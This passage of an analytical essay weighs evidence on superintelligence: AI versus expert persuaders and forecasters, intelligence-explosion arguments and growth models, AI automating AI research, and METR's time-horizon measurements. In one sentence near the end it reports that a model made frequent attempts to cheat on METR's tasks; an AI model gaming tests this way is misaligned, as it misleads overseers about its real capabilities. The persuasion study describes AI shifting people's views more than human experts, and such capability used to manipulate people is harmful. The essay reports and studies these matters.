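| Half as long | 9.3 | 10 |
| A tenth as long | 36 | 50 |
| A fiftieth as long | 83 | 250 |

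The factor of five is therefore not a law of nature. But nobody knows how large $r$ could be in most sciences, and it will often be small. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. A sign that seems reliable can still mislead them, as it did with the heart drugs, where suppressing the extra heartbeats was supposed to predict better survival.

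Things other than experiments might also hold a project up. Genewein and colleagues expect that any cognitive tasks that still require humans would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. A shortage of computing power may delay AI research itself. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan stress that new abilities take time to affect the economy, since firms have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation.

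### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a more easily tested claim. They argue that there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it did in chess. They think that in many others, much of the error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the best possible level.

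Their first example is forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, where they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" people who have had training. They expect this to hold most firmly when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction for their other example, persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, lists these among predictions that are "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". That verdict needs checking against the predictions' conditions, which exclude many apparent counterexamples. An AI that beats an untrained person doesn't refute the claim, and neither does one that wins narrowly, although "meaningfully" has no stated threshold.

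### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

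The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to use, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some later had eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

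| Persuaders | How many | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | Six models | About 13 points |

In the two experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

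In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage apparently came from speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

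This is evidence of high returns to speed, one of the three forms of superintelligence. It gives little sign of returns to quality, because nobody has shown that these models understand people more deeply than a champion debater does, but it doesn't rule them out. Speed may also have diminishing returns, because persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 went with about four extra points, so another four might take well over 100 claims, more than most people would read in a quarter of an hour.

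The study meets the condition about trained humans but not the others. The persuaders worked alone and without automated tools during the conversations, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. Pasting in prepared paragraphs would have made the persuaders much faster, and speed was what they lacked. Changing one's mind about a policy is also not an act against one's own interest. Giving away part of a £1 bonus comes closer, but the cost is tiny and many people are glad to have helped a children's charity.

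So the prediction still stands as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, but their reason for it looks weaker, at least for persuasion by text, because well-prepared experts were some way below the best possible performance. When the researchers asked again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

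### AI against the best forecasters

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants estimated the probabilities of events over the summer, such as an American state or EU country restricting the building of data centres.

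This result is notable, but the sample is small. The Cup has only about fifty questions, and humans took the top two places in the previous one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a competing start-up, called such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a founder of Preseen used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million on a prediction market. This is weaker evidence than a tournament with a fixed list of entrants, because people mostly hear about the gamblers who won.

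In a larger comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, concluded in July that AI had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best records, on the institute's own set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human predictions date from July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, whereas research has found that teams consistently do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound and concerns exactly the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor specified.

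The Cup therefore doesn't meet their conditions either. Some of its entrants were highly skilled, and the humans could use automated tools, including AI. But its questions ranged well beyond geopolitics, it was not a test against organised teams of trained forecasters, and finishing just ahead of two humans is not clearly a "meaningful" lead. We would expect a tie at this point if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that people are already near the limit, but also if AI were on its way past us.

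As in persuasion, speed explains much of the progress. The forecaster who works with Preseen thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. Developers can also remove a system's access to later information, test it on past events, change its instructions and test it again, which human forecasters cannot do to themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that programs which improve greatly by playing against themselves, as in Go, would be the exception. Practising on old questions is a much weaker version of self-play, because there are only so many of them.

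AI also does worse on questions that matter more for decisions. A government choosing a policy wants to know what would happen if it adopted the policy. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the institute still think AI is behind the top superforecasters.

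### How much room is left in forecasting

A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves suggests that forecasting may have little room to improve. It found that prediction markets were only 3 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models for American football and 6 per cent more accurate for cinema takings. Scott Alexander replies in his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to make teams as equal as possible, because people don't want to watch a match whose result is obvious.

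World events seem to be more predictable than sport. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Prediction markets improved on that by 0.04 for sport, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions.

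Alexander tries to estimate the limit. On his scale, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional human forecasters about 35 and the best human team between 40 and 50. Perfect foresight would score about 100. He assumes the remaining improvement might be as large as some earlier one, such as the step from statistical models to prediction markets, or the gap between the best team and ordinary professionals. A third estimate is based on the lead machines have gained in chess. The three estimates of the limit are 56, 65 and 85. He admits that this is rough arithmetic, and the results depend mostly on which comparisons he chose. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

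Even then, the gain may sound small. By Alexander's estimates, if a prediction market puts an event at 50 per cent and the event later happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent.

But an AI can average 54 per cent and still disagree sharply with the market. Suppose many events are priced at 50 per cent, and an AI correctly gives half of them a 64 per cent chance and the other half a 36 per cent chance. Of the events that happen, 64 per cent come from the first group and 36 per cent from the second, so the average probability the AI gave them is $0.64^2 + 0.36^2$, or about 54 per cent. Someone who followed its advice at even odds would win 64 bets out of every 100 and make a great deal of money, until other people bought the same AI and the prices moved.

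## Whether machines that improve machines would keep accelerating

An AI that does AI research well can help produce a better AI, which might then do the research better still. In Good's intelligence explosion, this process repeats, with each machine designing a better one until machines far surpass human intelligence.

The repetition matters, because a single round might produce a machine only slightly better than its designers. But repeating the process doesn't guarantee a large overall improvement. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Better chips, for example, have helped engineers design better chips for decades without an explosion.

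### The premise that carries the distance

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a proof by mathematical induction. The proof starts from the first machine more intelligent than any human, including the people who made it. Suppose the machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers.

1. Such a machine exists.
2. If nothing intervenes, each machine in the series will create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio.
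3. Enough increases of that size add up to superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence if nothing intervenes.

If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses for illustration, steps of 10 per cent would get there in 49 generations.

Nearly all of that distance comes from the second step, which relies on the proportionality thesis that the ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers describes how this could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than its designer, as Good expected, but the gains would never compound to more than about 21 per cent, so none would be a superintelligence.

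His evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it concerns design skill rather than intelligence, since people more intelligent than Turing designed no computers. Thorstad is right on both points, and one example from the 1930s and 1940s could hardly support a claim about 49 generations anyway.

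Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But he argues that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still have some of the same effects.

### How the doublings add up

The argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose that AI research goes twice as fast every time AI systems double in ability, and that the first doubling takes one year. If each doubling requires $w$ times as much work as the one before, doubling number $n$ takes

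$$t_n = \left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

years. Everything then depends on whether $w$ is more or less than 2.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Years for the first four doublings | Years for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 2.0 | The total never exceeds 2 years |
| 1.5 times | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | 3.8 | The total never exceeds 4 years |
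| 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | The pace stays steady |
| 3 times | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | 113 | Progress slows down |

So research can get harder at every step and still accelerate, as long as each step takes less than twice as much work as the one before. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked through the case in the first row. He assumed the first doubling would take two years, and the series reached infinity after four years.

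No real system will do that. In the second row, the eleventh doubling would take three weeks and the twenty-first about a day. At some point people or machines will reach a step that they can't shorten. For example, training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, the doublings in the second row would take 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months, and all later ones would take three months each. Acceleration would end after about three years, with systems 32 times as able as at the start. But their ability would still grow 16-fold every year until something else ran short.

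The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a more general result. He calls the time taken by each round of the loop the generation time. Ability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit into two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, eventually exceed any number of years, so ability never becomes infinite, however much each round achieves. If all rounds take equally long, ability never becomes infinite either, though it can still grow faster than exponentially, because each round may bring a bigger percentage gain than the last.

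### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times ours.

He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population, which implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This example shows the risk of extending an accelerating curve without asking what drives it. It is less damaging to Chalmers,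 whose argument needs the loop to run only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

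Bloom's 18-fold increase was spread over about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more work than the one before. That is far below the 100 per cent at which, by the arithmetic above, acceleration stops. If chips had designed their own successors and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, Moore's law would have sped up greatly.

They didn't, because companies had to hire more people, and the supply of people does not double whenever chips improve. Programs are different because their owners can copy them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of economic arguments, shows that standard models in which research drives growth generally produce explosive growth once output can buy more labour. Thorstad is right that better researchers can't increase the number of ideas left to find, but the pace of discovery also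 depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

His third objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, as Amdahl's formula implies. If people still had to do a tenth of the research, machines could never make research more than ten times as fast. But this limit rises as machines take over more of the work, and a tenfold acceleration would already be enormous.

Fourth, physical limits and cost are good reasons to doubt that hardware can keep improving at its old pace. The smallest features of transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints matter less to an intelligence explosion driven by software, which would make better use of existing chips, although software has limits too.

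Thorstad's fifth objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The most complex chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

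But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the unit. A steady rise in a chess player's rating, for example, is also exponential growth in their odds of winning. Chalmers concedes something similar about his own argument, which would fail on a logarithmic version of any scale on which it succeeds. An explosion depends on how much faster AI research goes when AI improves, and Thompson's five fields don't include AI research.

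The objection about ideas could still hold if combined with this one. Suppose each doubling of computing power added a fixed amount to the speed of research instead of doubling it, so that the speed went from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. If each doubling also took 14 per cent more work than the one before, the doublings would get shorter up to the eighth and longer from then on. Together, the two objections describe an acceleration that fades out, which neither establishes alone.

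### Superintelligence without an explosion

All five objections are about accelerating growth, so they don't rule out slower routes to superintelligence. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, a rate he considers too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase by 2046 would still astonish most people. Developers could also keep adding chips, data and human researchers, as they have so far, whether or not machines help with the research.

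If the explosion argument fails, superintelligence remains possible and may still be likely, but there is one less reason to expect it soon after human-level AI. How much later it would come depends on how hard each further step is. In the last row of the table, a thousandfold gain takes more than a century.

### What the growth models add

Economists have long had a model of research that gets harder, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Ord gives its central equation, which comes from Charles Jones (1995):

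$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves.
- $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is how productive it is.
- $\lambda$ is at most 1. It is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.
- $\beta$ is greater than 0, and it is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

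With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of $A$ falls over time. But suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour then equals the computing power $C$ multiplied by the efficiency $A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Replacing $L$ with $CA$ gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Economists usually express this as a ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, which has to be above 1.

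*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent assessment, and its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, those values would mean that each doubling takes about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much work as the last, which is low enough for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if $r$ stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They add that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

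In this model, the number of researchers of a given quality grows. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That seems fair, but the estimates of $r$ support speed and collective superintelligence much more directly than quality superintelligence.

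The equation also leaves out experiments. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month. A million automated researchers might choose better experiments than a thousand people would, but they couldn't run more. If the next generation of models required experiments ten times as large, they could run only 100 a month. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. But it may be possible to learn enough from small experiments, as researchers already do to some extent.

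The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on how much computing power is available. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress has multiplied training efficiency by about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only until they have caught up with the computing power available for training. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms and get little benefit until somebody built more data centres. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because their employers kept making the runs larger.

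Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) model several feedback loops at once. Better AI could help design better chips, and could also earn money to buy more of them. These loops are slower than the software loop because factories take years to build. But loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can be strong enough together. Davidson and colleagues found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate, though nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

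### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, made a first attempt to compare current systems with the threshold. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They take $r$ to be 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort put into improving them have both been growing about threefold a year. Progress would therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubled the productivity of AI research, or raised it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

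This approach also answers part of Thorstad's fifth objection. It doesn't matter whether a point on the index is a large or a small amount of intelligence, because the calculation uses the index only to link better algorithms with faster research.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said that newer models made them about four times as productive, which works out at an increase of about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, the models would have had to make staff about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, and if the true figure is two, the increase is only about 4 per cent per point. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

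The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If $r$ is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, just below the 9 per cent from the survey. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which models became much more useful for research, so the latest gains may be larger. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

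Most of the other evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code the company approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, and that its engineers merge about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. By Anthropic's own index, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

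These figures, which no outsider has the data to check, show that the companies use AI a great deal, but not that progress has sped up by similar factors. Code is only one input to research, and more lines aren't always better. Even if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, the whole would be only about 1.35 times faster, assuming that this work had taken 26 per cent of the time. This fits Anthropic's statement that it has seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and at the recent rate of automation that might not take long.

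### An acceleration in some abilities only

AI research could also accelerate without leading to superintelligence. The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. They think these are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad capabilities that most of the economy depends on. An automated researcher can change a training program, run it and soon see whether the result is better, whereas a biologist may have to wait months for the results of an animal experiment.

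Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. A program that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. After such a spurt, acceleration would continue only if AI also began to improve the process that had become the bottleneck.

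Narrow progress might still spread. A system searching for better benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a discovery could quickly broaden progress, since systems using the algorithm would need much less data in fields where data are scarce.

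## What trends in AI performance can and cannot predict

Many forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate a measure that has risen steadily for years, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, without relying on machines that improve machines. These forecasts assume that money buys computing power, that computing power reduces a model's errors in predicting text, that smaller errors let the model do more tasks, and that success on more tasks indicates greater general ability. Researchers have measured the earlier steps much better than the later ones.

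### From money to prediction error

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly rates. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year for a decade, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to about a third each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

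They acknowledge considerable uncertainty in each rate. One study they cite estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year instead of threefold. Over ten years, that change would make the total about 1,000 times larger.

Spending seems the least able to keep growing at its old rate. An industry that spent $100 billion this year and increased its spending 2.5-fold every year would be spending nearly $10 trillion a year in five years, and more than the world's current annual output in eight. If spending levelled off but chips and algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

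The effect of computing power on prediction error is the best-measured part of the chain. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its error is larger the less probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power for training. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and they usually write them as a power law:

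$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the average error and $C$ is the computing power used for training. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find $E$, $a$ and $b$ by fitting the curve to many training runs of different sizes.

In a 2022 fit by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, $b$ is about 0.15. At that value, ten times the computing power removes about 30 per cent of the error above $E$, and removing half of that error takes about 90 times the computing power. By their formula, their model Chinchilla was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 6.9 equally likely pieces of text. Ten times the computing power would reduce that number to 6.4, and no amount would reduce it below 5.4.

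OpenAI used scaling laws to accurately predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Genewein and colleagues consider the laws highly predictive over a limited range, but add that simple versions sometimes break down.

### From prediction error to performance

The formula doesn't predict what a model can do at 6.4 that it couldn't do at 6.9. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will complete the task 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. So as errors fall smoothly, a model can go quite suddenly from usually failing to usually succeeding, at a point that depends on the task. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but it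 also reported a task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Most forecasters therefore extrapolate performance directly instead of starting from prediction error. One measure they use is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch assigns each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and, as with IQ, ratios between scores are not meaningful.

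Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, have since taken the lead. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI data, reports that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's internal version.

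The link to effective compute looks reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and extra chips help as much as better algorithms, that implies about 15 points a year, which is close to the observed rate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 4.5-point figure also comes from past scores on the index.

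### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, explains how METR obtained the lengths. It paid people to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to models and fitted a curve to their results, which has the form

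$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people a time $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds at a 50 per cent success rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's horizon at 4 hours for an 80 per cent success rate. These two figures fit a curve with $k = 1$, on which the model completes 94 per cent of one-hour tasks and 9 per cent of 160-hour tasks, and reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99 per cent success, though many employers would care most about that figure. Distinguishing a 99 per cent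 success rate from 97 per cent takes hundreds of tasks with almost no flaws in them.

The length of a model's time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the revised set. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, while *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to another set of machine-learning tasks, puts it at about 38 hours. The growth rates are closer. Horizons double every 4.8 months in the WeirdML data and every four months in METR's, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

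The index and the horizon also measure much the same progress in different units. Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. If the index rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, so linear growth in the index would correspond to exponential growth in the horizon.

### From 16 hours to a working year

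A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 months | Mid-2028 |
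| 7 months | 49 months | Spring 2030 |

Choosing the starting level is a smaller problem than deciding which doubling time will hold. Extrapolating from WeirdML's 38 hours in February 2026, at WeirdML's own doubling time, also gives mid-2028.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Raising that training's share of computing from 1 to 50 per cent gives it a 50-fold boost, which cannot be repeated because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. A levelling-off of spending could also slow growth. If horizons keep pace with effective compute, it would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about 6.4 months, and seven doublings would take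 45 months instead of 28.

The trend may also have become steeper. METR used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that the company's models have been improving almost twice as fast, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

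If the middle row of the table is right, then in mid-2028 a model will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a year. It would match one skilled worker in one kind of work, which is far short of superintelligence. Some tasks also take a year because of their volume rather than their difficulty. A program that translates one page well can translate a year's worth of pages without being any more intelligent.

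Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, with 20,000 experts, amounts to 200,000 working years. Reaching it would take another 17.6 doublings, which at four months each would extend the trend to 2034. This date has very little support. A project on that scale draws on many people's different knowledge and often has to wait for experiments, so it isn't just a longer version of a one-person task. It is also far larger than any task in METR's data.

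### When people are the measuring stick

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so this measure doesn't cover tasks that nobody can do. For example, no amount of thinking time would let a grandmaster reliably beat the best chess programs, so the difficulty of beating them can't be measured in hours. A model that already passed every task in a human-timed test could become far more capable without its score changing.

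*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, has a related problem. Because people also fail at long tasks, the post measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period, and the post suggests that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. But this measure becomes infinite once a model is more reliable than the testers at every length, which takes only a finite improvement. The testers were also contractors with much less experience of the particular problems than the people who normally work on them.

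METR's suite reached a practical limit before this. The testers had at most eight hours, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. By January the newest models failed relatively few tasks even in the revised suite. When a model passes almost every task, the point where its curve crosses 50 per cent lies beyond most of the data, so a few results can move that point a long way. METR therefore considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat.

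Longer tasks would help, but measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. If METR wanted five people to attempt each of 20 year-long tasks at $50 an hour, it would have to pay $10 million and wait a year, during which horizons might grow eightfold. On 20 November it published an updated suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer, whose lengths METR has estimated.

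### Why a high score can mislead

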